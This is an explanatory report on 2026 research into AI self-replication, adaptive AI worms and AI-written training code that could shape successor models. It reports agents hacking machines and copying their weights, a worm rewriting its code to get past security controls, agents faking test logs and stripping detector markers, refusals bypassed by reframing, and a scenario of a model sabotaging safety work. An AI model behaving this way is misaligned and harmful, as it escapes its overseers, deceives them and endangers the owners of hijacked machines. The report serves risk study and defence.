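In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research combined hacking and copying in a single task. Each run used two containers on an isolated network. The agent started in one, which also held the weights and harness to copy. The other ran the target, a vulnerable web application, on a machine with suitable processors. A single prompt named the target and told the agent to break in and set up a working copy there, and nobody helped it after that.

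The researchers tracked eight milestones. The first four cover the break-in: finding the web application, getting login details for the machine behind it, logging in and gaining full control. The last four cover the copying: finding the model files, getting the weights onto the target, starting the inference software and receiving an answer from the copy.

The researchers built four deliberately weak targets. Each had one common, easily exploited flaw and none of the defences a real company would normally have, such as a web application firewall or an intrusion detection system. Each application also stored login details for its own machine, which real web applications rarely expose. After getting into an application, a real intruder would usually need further steps to control the machine.

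The table gives the results against the first target. The percentages leave out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Weights it copied | Refusals / all runs | Gained full control | Moved the weights | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 / 36 | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 / 43 | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 4 / 40 | 97% | 97% | 81% |
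| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 3 / 50 | 96% | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 42 / 127 | 91% | 26% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 46 / 82 | 94% | 81% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 77 / 124 | 64% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Its own | 1 / 26 | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Its own | 0 / 31 | 81% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 11 / 59 | 58% | 56% | 33% |

Leaving out refusals makes sense in a test of capability, but it raises some models' results considerably. When every run is counted, GPT-5.4 drops from 33 to 15 per cent and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B from 19 to 7, while Opus 4.6 drops only from 81 to 72.

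Refusals were also an unreliable barrier. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 62 per cent of runs against the first target, none of 114 runs against the second and 78 per cent of 421 runs at the next stage. The researchers suspected that the name of a target in the prompt had triggered refusals, so they built an alternative. Describing the task as a hacking contest or a safety evaluation could also get round a refusal. Anyone with an open model's weights can train it to stop refusing.

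### Where the attempts fail

Qwen3.5-122B-A10B accepted the task in 47 runs. It gained full control of the target in 64 per cent of them, found the model files in 26 per cent and produced a working copy in 19 per cent. Most of the runs that failed after gaining full control failed at a handover between two agents. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the researchers had the first agent break in and then start a second one, with a fresh memory, to do the copying. In half of the runs that gained full control, the second agent never got started. All nine runs that moved the weights produced a working copy.

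Part of this model's low score may therefore reflect how the test was set up. Air and colleagues attribute most failures after the handover to agents running out of room for text or to transfers timing out. They did not tune the harness for any of the open models, and a better harness would probably raise the success rate.

Other models failed later in the process. Qwen3.6-27B moved its weights in 27 of 48 runs but started the inference software in only 16. GPT-5.4 moved the weights in 29 of 36 runs and started the software in 12. GPT-5 moved them in 20 of 47 and never started the software.

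The three Claude models show the same thing over time. Opus 4, from May 2025, already gained full control of the target in every run, so the rise from 6 per cent to 81 per cent for Opus 4.6, released nine months later, came entirely from better copying and installation. A test of hacking alone would not have shown this improvement. However, the target was too easy to reveal any improvement in hacking, and against a well-defended machine most runs might fail at the break-in.

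Comparisons between the open and private models are rougher, because the Claude and GPT agents did the whole task in one session with a different harness, while the Qwen models used the handover. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B scored the same, but GPT-5.4 had the harder task because it had to install a 119-gigabyte model and Qwen3.6-27B a much smaller one. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen scored higher than the 122-billion-parameter one, but the difference could be chance. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly lie between 22 and 47 per cent for the smaller model and between 10 and 33 per cent for the larger.

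### Copies that make copies

To test whether a copy could repeat the process, Air and colleagues saved the machines on which Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had installed itself and used them as starting points. These copies broke into a second target and produced another working copy in 9 per cent of runs. At the third step, the figure was 6 per cent. The copies gained full control of the target in at least 94 per cent of runs at both steps, but most attempts failed during the copying, as the original's had.

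In that experiment, the researchers' software started each new step. The researchers also ran a chain in which the agents did this themselves, on four ordinary virtual machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the Canadian machine. It broke into the American machine, copied its own weights, harness and prompt there, and started the copy. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the copy there did the same to the Indian one. Each target had a different flaw, and the prompt contained no information about later targets. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped the experiment while the last copy was still running.

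This was the first demonstration of language models breaking into machines and copying themselves in a chain, and it meets the definition of a replicator. It does not show that such chains are reliable. This model succeeded against the first target one time in three, and if every hop succeeded at that rate, only about one chain in 27 would complete three hops. Each machine's address list also included the next target, so the agents never had to search for one.

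The hops averaged 54 minutes, but at one gigabit a second the 54-gigabyte file would take only about seven minutes to transfer. Unless the connections were much slower, most of the time was spent on the break-in and the installation. If so, a faster network would do little to speed up the spread of a small model, but an agent better at installing software could speed it up considerably.

### Private models

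The 81 per cent figure for Opus 4.6 is the rate at which Claude, running on Anthropic's servers, installed Qwen, not the rate at which Claude can copy itself. If Anthropic had cut off access during a run, the agent would have stopped, but any copy of Qwen it had already started would have kept running.

The Palisade experiment showed that some private models can already handle the later stages of copying, at least for a model that fits on two processors. It did not test whether a private model could reach its own weights file or get that file past the developer's network controls.

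The developer's own data centres already hold the weights and the processors, so an AI system making an unauthorised copy there would not need to send out a large file or find new hardware. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small unauthorised deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

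### From the test network to the internet

An agent on the open internet would have to find its own targets. Air and colleagues think this is probably the main bottleneck for now, because only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have suitable processors, and the agent needs one that is reachable and vulnerable. An agent with money could rent a machine instead of hacking one.

The most recent evidence concerns smaller models and cheaper machines. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic on whether models could replicate across household devices. GLM-5.2, a large Chinese model, and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) adds that the tests left out some security steps,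 so they too provide more evidence about copying than about breaking in.

Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could already complete many of the individual steps, but made mistakes when they had to combine them. A model with nine billion parameters got the inference software working on eight of nine types of hardware, which suggests that even small models can complete a stage that GPT-5 failed in the Palisade tests.

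Qwen3.6-27B achieved its one-in-three success rate under easier conditions, with a powerful processor available and an easy target whose address it knew. Cheap devices are less uniform and have far less memory, so an agent has more to work out at each step. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would match GLM-5.2 on their tests by the end of the year if the models kept improving at their historical rate.

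## Could a population of copies sustain itself and grow?

A population of copies grows if each copy produces, on average, more than one working copy before somebody removes it. Two research teams got AI agents to spread this way in 2026, but on isolated networks where every machine was undefended and easy to enter. Growth on the open internet would depend on how many suitable machines a copy can find, how often it gets into them and how long it survives.

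### Offspring per copy

Mathematicians describe this kind of growth as a branching process, in which each member of one generation leaves a random number of offspring in the next. Suppose that each copy tries N targets and that each attempt succeeds with probability p. The average number of offspring is then

R = N × p.

Epidemiologists use the same quantity, the reproduction number (R), for infectious diseases. If R is one or less, the line is certain to die out, because even at exactly one, chance fluctuations eventually end it. If R is above one, the line may grow without limit, but it can still die out while it is small.

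The table shows how many targets a copy would need at the lowest and highest rates Air and colleagues measured for Qwen3.5-122B (6 and 19 per cent) and at Qwen3.6-27B's rate of one in three.

| Success rate per target | Fewest targets for R above 1 | R with that many targets | Chance that the line dies out anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 17 | 1.02 | 96% |
| 19% | 6 | 1.14 | 72% |
| one in three | 4 | 1.33 | 43% |

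To get the last column, let q be the chance that a line starting from one copy dies out. With four targets and p = 1/3, an attempt adds nothing to the line's survival if it fails, which has probability 2/3, or if it succeeds but the new copy's own line dies out, which has probability q/3. The line dies out only if this happens for all four targets, so

q = (2/3 + q/3)⁴.

The smallest solution, about 0.43, is the chance that a line started by one copy dies out. Much of that risk comes at the start, since the first copy has a 20 per cent chance of leaving no offspring. Releasing five copies on separate machines would cut the chance of losing every line to about 1.5 per cent.

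These figures assume that attempts are independent, that every target is as weak as the ones in the tests, and that there is no defender. None of these assumptions would hold on the internet. Copies with the same weights tend to fail in the same ways, so if one copy fails against a machine, the others probably will too. In the extreme case, where a copy's four attempts always succeed or fail together, R is still 1.33 but the line dies out 81 per cent of the time.

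The success rate can also change between generations. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 installs Qwen, the next generation consists of Qwen agents, which have a lower success rate.

N can also change, because it equals the number of attempts a copy makes each day multiplied by the number of days it survives. A copy that makes one attempt a day and succeeds a third of the time must survive more than three days on average for the population to grow. Halving its survival time lowers R as much as halving its success rate, so defenders who can't keep copies out could still stop the growth by finding them quickly.

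### Doubling times

Once a population is growing steadily, its size after t days is

n(t) = n(0) × 2^(t/D),

where n(0) is the starting number and D is the doubling time in days. If D is three days, 30 days contain ten doublings, and one copy becomes 1,024. After 60 days there would be about a million.

The doubling time, D, depends on R and on the generation time, G, which is how long a copy takes to produce its offspring. The formula is D = G × ln 2 / ln R. With a generation time of one day, the population doubles every day at R = 2, every 2.4 days at R = 1.33 and every 7.3 days at R = 1.1. When R is only just above the threshold, the population grows slowly, which gives defenders more time to push R below it.

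No population can keep doubling for long, because it runs out of targets. If copies choose targets at random, they waste more and more attempts on machines that other copies already occupy. A population that starts with R = 1.33 stops growing once it holds a quarter of the vulnerable machines, unless the copies can avoid the occupied ones.

### A worm that reasons about its targets

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments. An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of break-in methods, so defenders can stop it by patching the flaws it uses. The worm in this experiment used a language model to work out a separate attack for each machine. The team used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single 80-gigabyte processor, and did not train it further.

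The researchers built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and small connected devices. Each machine had at least one planted weakness, either a publicly known software flaw or a common setup mistake. The worm started on one machine with no information about the others and ran for seven days without human help. The researchers repeated this 15 times.

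On average, the worm gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and installed a working agent on 20.4, or 62 per cent of the network. The longest chain reached seven generations, and the average was 5.1. The worm installed an agent on about 88 per cent of the machines it controlled, whereas many of the runs by Air and colleagues gained control but then failed at copying. One likely reason is that the worm's harness handled routine work, such as file transfers, that small models often get wrong.

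Another is that many machines did not need the weights. When the worm took over a machine with a suitable graphics processor, it installed the model there. A weaker machine received only the agent's software, which sent its queries to a machine running the model. The agents on weaker machines are not copies of the model, so 20.4 overstates how often the weights spread. But this arrangement greatly increases the number of useful targets, because the worm can work from machines that could not run the model.

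The worm also depends on the machines that run its model. If defenders removed all of them, the remaining agents would have nothing to reason with. Guan and colleagues therefore go too far in arguing that disabling any subset of the infected machines would not stop the worm. Their argument is that the remaining machines would share out the work and could break into cleaned machines again. In the experiment, machines outside the network supplied the reasoning at first, to represent an earlier stage of the worm's spread.

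The agents also cooperated, which the simple branching model leaves out. They divided up targets, skipped machines that others had already taken and shared stolen passwords, so one agent's success could make the next attempt easier. They also read published security notices and used them to exploit three flaws that became public in 2026, after the AI model's training data ended.

The total of 20.4 machines can't be used to estimate R for the wider internet. In any finished family tree, every copy except the first has exactly one parent, so the average number of offspring is always just below one, however quickly the population grew at first. The test network also had a much higher proportion of vulnerable machines than a real one. As Guan and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment tested whether the worm could adapt to realistic weaknesses, not whether it could find rare targets or avoid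 active monitoring. If only one machine in ten were vulnerable, each copy would have to examine ten times as many to produce the same number of offspring.

The team withheld much of the harness, including details of its tools and how it guides the model's reasoning. They also chose not to build features that would hide the worm or make it hard to remove. Only the team has the source code, though their university is setting up a process to vet other researchers who ask for access. Before publishing, the team told several Canadian government bodies about the threat.

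On several occasions, the worm rewrote its own code after failed attempts without being asked to, in some cases to get around security controls on the machine. The researchers therefore did not rely on any safeguards inside the virtual machines and placed four layers of containment outside them. A filter blocked outgoing traffic by default. A stand-in for the internet supplied only software saved in advance. The physical servers closed off any remaining ways out, and a cryptographic check prevented the agent from starting outside the test network. Other software monitored these protections and repaired them if they failed.

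### Television boxes and other cheap devices

The worm needed at least some machines with powerful processors. The household devices in the Anthropic study by Zhou and Freeman are far weaker, but they are cheap, numerous and often badly secured.

The two researchers began with computing power, buying 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each and running a 26-billion-parameter model across them (Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*). 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news article on the study, adds that each box had four gigabytes of memory and handled two of the model's layers, the successive stages of its calculation. The boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that rate, if an agent had to write 100,000 tokens to set up one copy (an invented figure), the writing alone would take three days. The researchers installed the model themselves, so this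 part of the study shows only that such devices can run it.

A second test covered installing a model on nine types of unfamiliar hardware, including a small hobbyist computer board, a Mac and a gaming graphics card. The agent that succeeded on eight of them ran on Qwen3.5-9B but installed a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, so it was not copying itself. The test still matters for growth because an agent that can read error messages and try again has many more possible targets than a worm with fixed code, which stops at any device its author did not plan for.

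Agents improved when the researchers gave them their predecessors' notes on what had been tried and what had gone wrong. 华尔街见闻 reports that Qwen3.5-9B installed the software in 45 per cent of attempts in the first generation and in 61 to 84 per cent in later ones, with no change to its weights. If installation were the only obstacle, a copy with two targets would have an R of 0.9 at first and between 1.2 and 1.7 later. A population could therefore start below the threshold and rise above it, if the first few copies survived long enough to pass on their notes. Letting the small model consult Claude Opus 4.8 did not help, apparently because it could not produce useful questions.

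The end-to-end test used eight emulated Android devices on an isolated network. The agent had to find each device, get in, transfer the files, start a model and launch the next agent. With GLM-5.2 directing the process, the agents reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. As Saxton explains, the researchers had removed authentication from the port through which the agents entered, so the agents never had to get past a password. The results are therefore an upper bound.

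The agents installed Llama 3.1 8B on the devices but relied on GLM-5.2 for reasoning, and GLM-5.2 is far too large for a TV box. A population that depended on it would still need powerful hardware somewhere. To run entirely on household devices, the population would need a small model that could direct the whole process, but the smaller models in the study still failed when they had to combine the steps.

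Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and thought that small replicators might be possible soon after. In early December 2026, the forecast remained unconfirmed. Meeting it would not in itself put a small replicator on the internet, because the benchmark is a test without passwords. The researchers write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

They expect such a replicator to be slow, with a doubling time of days. 华尔街见闻 cites their calculation for Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) that held more than two million devices at its peak. If each group of 15 devices ran one instance of the model, the botnet could run about 133,000 instances. A population that started with one group and doubled every three days would reach that size in 51 days if nothing slowed it down. Together, the devices would provide only about as much computing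 power as 40 H100s, a processor common in data centres.

### How well the objections hold up

One objection is that the data transfers would be easy to notice. The experts who spoke to Live Science were thinking of models of hundreds of gigabytes on monitored company networks. A model with eight billion parameters takes up about four gigabytes at half a byte each, roughly the size of a film. 华尔街见闻 suggests that network operators would still notice a TV box that suddenly moved several gigabytes. They might, but a TV box downloads that much whenever someone watches a film, so a large upload would be a more useful warning sign. A copy that downloaded its weights from a public library would avoid the upload. The objection is therefore much stronger for large models on closely watched networks than for small ones in people's homes.

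Hardware is a more serious constraint, because the models that fit on one cheap device are still poor agents. Saxton ran a one-billion-parameter model on a home computer board with four gigabytes of memory. It wrote about 13 tokens a second, over 30 times as fast as the linked TV boxes. But when Saxton gave it a list of three household devices and told it to refuse requests for any other, it tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't listed. A version with four billion parameters needed more memory than the board had free. This was one evening's test with six prompts, so it is limited evidence about small models in general, but a replicator does face a trade-off. It can use a weak model that runs on one device, or a better one that needs many devices and runs slowly. Small models improve each year, which eases the trade-off.

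Splitting a model across stolen machines also makes it fragile, since owners unplug, restart and replace their devices. The model stops whenever one machine is missing. If each of 15 boxes is switched on and connected 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all 15 will be available only 46 per cent of the time. Spare boxes that hold the same layers would solve this, but each instance would then need more devices, so the population would have fewer instances.

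Defenders would also respond, and they have had some success against worms before. *AI Replication* (Rohlf, 2024) points out that worms spreading across the whole internet were common until the 2010s and then became rarer. Attackers found it more profitable to keep valuable software flaws for quiet use, defenders got better at detecting and disrupting worms, software became harder to exploit, patches arrived sooner, and the machines on the internet became more varied. An agent that adapts to each machine would be less hindered by that variety, and one that reads security notices may outpace slow patching. The other barriers still apply. A worm's activity is still easy to notice, and an attacker with a valuable flaw still has good reason not to waste it on a worm.

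Rohlf also argued that no existing model had the hacking skills to replicate. That was reasonable in October 2024, but experiments in 2026 have made it out of date. In the same essay, Rohlf predicted that AI would help defenders much more than attackers, because defenders could use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems. Guan and colleagues likewise suggest adapting their worm to find and patch weaknesses. This should help companies that maintain their systems, but it does little for a cheap TV box whose manufacturer no longer issues updates. Basic rules for manufacturers may do more to protect such devices. Britain, for example, has banned weak default passwords on connected devices, which lowers p for every copy that tries to get in with one.

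It is less clear whether copies could pay for themselves. If two million hijacked devices provide only as much computing power as 40 data-centre processors, a replicator might do better to rent. Renting the one processor that Qwen3.6-27B needs costs $24 to $48 a day, and an agent that earned more than this could pay for further copies without hacking anything. Rohlf lists possible sources of income, from freelance writing to rewards for reporting software flaws, and notes that a single reward can reach tens of thousands of dollars. A reward of $10,000 would keep one copy running for 7 to 14 months. But anyone can use the same open model for the same work, without having to hide from banks and cloud companies, so competition should push the price of that work down towards the cost of running the model. An agent that turned to crime would avoid some of this competition but would attract investigators.

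Stolen devices are also harder to shut down than rented servers. A cloud company can cancel an account and shut down its server in minutes, but a population spread over thousands of homes has thousands of owners, most of whom would not know that anything was wrong. This is partly why Anthropic recommends both making systems harder to enter and preparing for replicators that are "here to stay", in a passage quoted by ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026).

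Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant interviewed by Live Science, thinks criminals using agents to speed up familiar attacks are a more realistic near-term concern than an AI system roaming the internet by itself. He is probably right, and his view fits the experiments, in which people told every agent to spread. But it mainly concerns who would start a population. Once a criminal launches a worm like the one Guan and colleagues built, it runs on victims' machines, so each new infection costs the criminal nothing more. If R is above one, the population can keep growing after the criminal loses interest or is arrested.

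## How could an AI system shape its successors through the code it writes?

An AI system that writes code for its developer can influence later models without copying itself. Developers use ordinary software to choose a model's training data, run the training, grade the model's answers and test the result, and AI systems now write much of that software. A fault in this software can change what the next model learns, or keep people from noticing what it has learned. Such faults already happen by accident. Whether a model could exploit them on purpose is more disputed, and the arguments rest mainly on scenarios and risk assessments.

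### How much of the code AI writes

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

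The 80 per cent covers the company's software in general, so Claude's share of the training code may be different. Anthropic tests each new model's ability to improve training code more directly. It gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview could make it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Code sped up as much as Mythos Preview's probably looks very different from the original, so a reviewer would have to rely heavily on the checks.

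People at Anthropic still choose which problems matter and which results to trust. In one project, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They designed every experiment and closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best, compared with the 23 per cent that two researchers had closed in about a week. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. Human control of the scoring rules is a safeguard because those rules determine what the agents work towards.

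Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of it. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. About one change in eight needed no such help, although a person may still have approved it. Steering a change doesn't require reading every line, so the 88 per cent figure doesn't measure how closely people checked the code.

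A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). In that article, the term means AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug their successors. The two statements can both be true if AI does a large share of the work but each further advance takes more work than the last.

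*When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, describes a July 2025 workshop where experts discussed two readings of this trend. Some observers see it as the start of fully automated AI research, and others as a mundane extension of existing software tools. The disagreement matters a great deal for forecasts of AI progress but less here, because even a mundane tool can put a fault into the next model.

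### Where the code touches the next model

Five kinds of code have a direct effect on a successor or on what its developers know about it.

| Code | What a fault or deliberate change could alter | How visible it would be |
|---|---|---|
| Data filters, which remove unwanted documents | The next model misses useful material, or sees material that engineers meant to exclude, such as the answers to its tests | Poor. Filters discard huge numbers of documents, and people read few of them |
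| Training scripts, which set the mix of data and the size of each update | How well the model learns and which data influences it most | Mixed. A large error crashes the run or spoils its progress charts, but a data source counted twice may look normal |
| Reward and grading code, which scores answers during training | What the model learns to do, since training reinforces whatever scores well | Poor. Scores rise, just as they would if training were going well |
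| Evaluations, which test the trained model | Nothing in the model itself, but engineers may release a faulty model or retrain a sound one | Uneven. Engineers investigate a surprising failure but may accept a false pass |
| Harness, which also keeps the logs | What every agent can do and what its overseers can see, as soon as the change goes live | Fairly good. Reviewers can read the change and engineers can reverse it |

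Faults in filters, training scripts and reward code affect the weights of the model they are used to train, so correcting the code later does not repair that model.

Anthropic trained three models without noticing a fault in its reward code. Language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and monitors read it for signs of misbehaviour. If the reward code also has access to this reasoning, training can teach the model to write what looks good, which makes the reasoning less useful as evidence. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward code in about 8 per cent of Mythos Preview's training episodes. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier, separate error had exposed less than 0.01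 per cent of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of its training.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks that someone reading 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have found the larger error. The arithmetic supports this. If 8 per cent of inputs are faulty, the chance that a sample of 100 contains at least one is

1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ = 99.98 per cent.

If a fault affected one input in 10,000, the same sample would catch it only about 1 per cent of the time, and a 95 per cent chance of catching it would take roughly 30,000 inputs. Redwood Research also suggests an automatic check that changes only the reasoning in an episode and looks for any change in the reward. This check could cover far more episodes than a person could read.

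Redwood Research guesses that these errors happened because many groups were building training tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It does not blame AI-written code. It also notes that Anthropic did not rely much on readable reasoning for its safety case, so the company may have guarded other parts of training more carefully. Even so, a deliberate change of the same size could plausibly have lasted as long as this accident.

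### Thompson's compiler

In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, described the clearest example of a hidden property that reproduces through code. His example concerns a compiler, a program that translates the source code people write into the binary code a machine runs. Programmers wrote the compiler for the C language in C itself, so they use the existing compiler to build each new version.

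Thompson began with a harmless consequence. Suppose programmers want the compiler to translate a new symbol for the vertical tab into that character's numeric code, 11. They write 11 into the compiler's source and compile it once. They can then replace the number in the source with the symbol itself, because the newly built compiler can translate it. The number no longer appears in that source, but every later compiler gets it from the one before.

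An attacker can use the same effect to hide a backdoor, a secret way into a system:

1. The attacker adds code to the compiler's source that recognises the Unix login program. Whenever the compiler translates that program, it now inserts a backdoor that accepts a secret password. The login program's own source stays clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source can find the addition.
2. The attacker adds a second piece of code that recognises the source of the compiler itself. When the compiler translates a new version of itself, this piece inserts both additions into the result.
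3. The attacker compiles the altered source once and installs the resulting binary as the official compiler.
4. The attacker deletes both additions from the source.

All the source code is now clean, but anyone who builds a new compiler from it has to use the installed binary, which puts both additions back. The new compiler does the same for the next one, and each of them puts the backdoor into every login program it builds. Reading the source will never reveal the problem, which is why Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

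An AI company could face a similar problem if a model tended to add a certain kind of flaw whenever it worked on training code, and that flaw gave its successor the same tendency. If engineers deleted the flaw from the current code, the next model would put it back.

The analogy with Thompson's compiler is weaker than it looks, because a compiler's output follows exactly from its source, while a model's weights also depend on the data, random choices during training and small differences in how processors do arithmetic. Thompson could specify the backdoor instruction by instruction, but a model that edits a training script can only make some habits more likely, with side effects it would find hard to predict. A learned habit may also weaken from one generation to the next, whereas the compiler's additions are copied perfectly. If a habit had an 80 per cent chance of surviving each generation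 (an invented figure), its chance of surviving five would be only 33 per cent.

An AI system could do better than Thompson's compiler at recognising code that has been rewritten. The second addition has to recognise the compiler's source, so a thorough rewrite of that source could defeat it. A capable model would still recognise training code after someone had reorganised it.

Unpredictable output also makes tampering harder for defenders to detect. In 2005 David A. Wheeler, a computer security researcher, published a test for Thompson's attack called diverse double-compiling. The tester compiles the compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the official compiler has not been tampered with, the final file should match it bit for bit. Training has no equivalent test, because two untampered runs of the same script can produce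 different weights, so there is no correct file to compare them with.

Wheeler's idea still works for some of the code around training. Two teams, or two unrelated models, could separately write the same data filter and compare which documents each version removes. They could do the same with a grader that uses fixed rules. This would catch a hidden change and many honest mistakes, but not a mistake in the instructions both followed.

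### Agents that rewrite their own code

Thompson's compiler only reproduces a change, while several research systems repeatedly change their own code and use tests to decide which changes to keep.

The best known takes its name from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for practical AI systems, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with experiments. They started with a single coding agent, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The system then repeated a cycle:

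1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent examines the records of its own attempts at a coding benchmark, proposes one new feature and adds that feature to its own code.
3. The resulting agent takes the benchmark, beginning with ten tasks and going on to more if it does well.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

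After 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of bug reports from real software projects, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had, for example, given themselves better editing tools and ways to review their own work. Choosing the best of many agents by their scores on the same tasks exaggerates the gain somewhat. But the new features also helped on other benchmarks and with other models, so much of the improvement was real.

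The archive keeps mediocre agents because a change that does little at first may become useful several generations later. When Zhang and colleagues always built on the latest agent instead, the results were worse. The results were also worse when the original agent made all the changes, which suggests that later agents had become better at improving agents as well as at fixing bugs.

Each successor was the same model, with the same weights, in a different harness, and it inherited every line of code that its parent had not edited. This makes the system closer to Thompson's compiler than to ordinary training, and a bad change could in principle pass unchanged from one agent to the next.

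Sakana AI, a company that took part in the research, described two cases of agents cheating when it announced the system in May 2025. One agent produced a false log showing that it had run and passed its tests, when it had run none. The researchers then asked the system to reduce such false reports, and scored agents with a detector that looked for certain markers in their logs. Some agents removed the markers, against their instructions, so the detector found nothing wrong. The researchers caught this because the system keeps a record of every change. Selection by score is enough to preserve a change that fools the scorer, so neither case requires an agent that plans for its descendants.

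Zhang and colleagues did not give agents control over the archive or the rules for choosing parents. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends their system by combining the part that does tasks and the part that produces new agents in a single program that agents can edit. An agent can therefore change how it makes later changes, and the method is no longer limited to coding. The archive remains, but reviewers have to examine the improvement procedure in every generation because agents can change it.

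Another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, uses a different measure of an agent's promise, which combines the scores of all the agent's descendants (*Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, 2026). This is a sensible way to find agents whose changes improve scores only in later generations. But because it selects agents for their effect on their successors, it would also favour a change that helped later generations cheat on the benchmark. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while it works on a task. This would make it difficult to test each new version before it acts.

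### Could a model sabotage its successor on purpose?

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, set out a scenario in *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems*. A fictional company uses a model to run its experiments, including those that test whether the model is misaligned. Training has given the model a goal the company does not want, and the model acts to preserve that goal in its successors.

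The model mislabels the parts of its own network involved in deception. It writes test scenarios that it will later recognise as tests. It adds bugs that make safety experiments look more successful than they were. Staff find some of these bugs but treat them as ordinary mistakes. When they ask the model to check the work, it recognises the work as its own and reports no problem.

This scenario avoids the main difficulty with the Thompson analogy, which is that writing a precise goal into a successor by editing training code would be very hard. Here the goal is already present, and the model only has to stop engineers from finding and removing it. A few misleading results might be enough, and those are much easier to produce than a particular disposition. The plan still depends on the goal surviving further training, which the model cannot guarantee. The goal would be most likely to survive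 if the company built the next model by training the current one further.

Google also warned in its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro that a capable but untrusted AI assistant "could subtly subvert development" as researchers came to depend on it.

Such a plan would take considerable skill. Hubinger says the model would have to make a good plan, follow it consistently in separate conversations, understand its own situation and avoid suspicion. Consistency may be the hardest, because many instances work on different parts of the code and cannot easily consult one another. A plan with many steps is also risky even when each step is nearly safe. Suppose, using invented figures, that a plan needs 50 bugs and that each has a 2 per cent chance of looking deliberate to a reviewer. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one looks deliberate is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent.

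Finding a suspicious bug does not help if the staff explain it away, as they do in Hubinger's story. Sabotage is easier to pass off as an accident when a model often makes mistakes. As models make fewer honest mistakes, a strange bug should stand out more, provided somebody is still looking.

Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change to its code. The company tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, which had got past the checks in place at the time. But these were ordinary bugs, so the result doesn't show how well the reviewer would catch flaws planted deliberately. If the same model writes and reviews the code, a goal that led it to plant a flaw could also lead it to approve that flaw. Review by a person or an unrelated model would be more independent, though Anthropic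 expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot keep up with the amount of code Claude writes.

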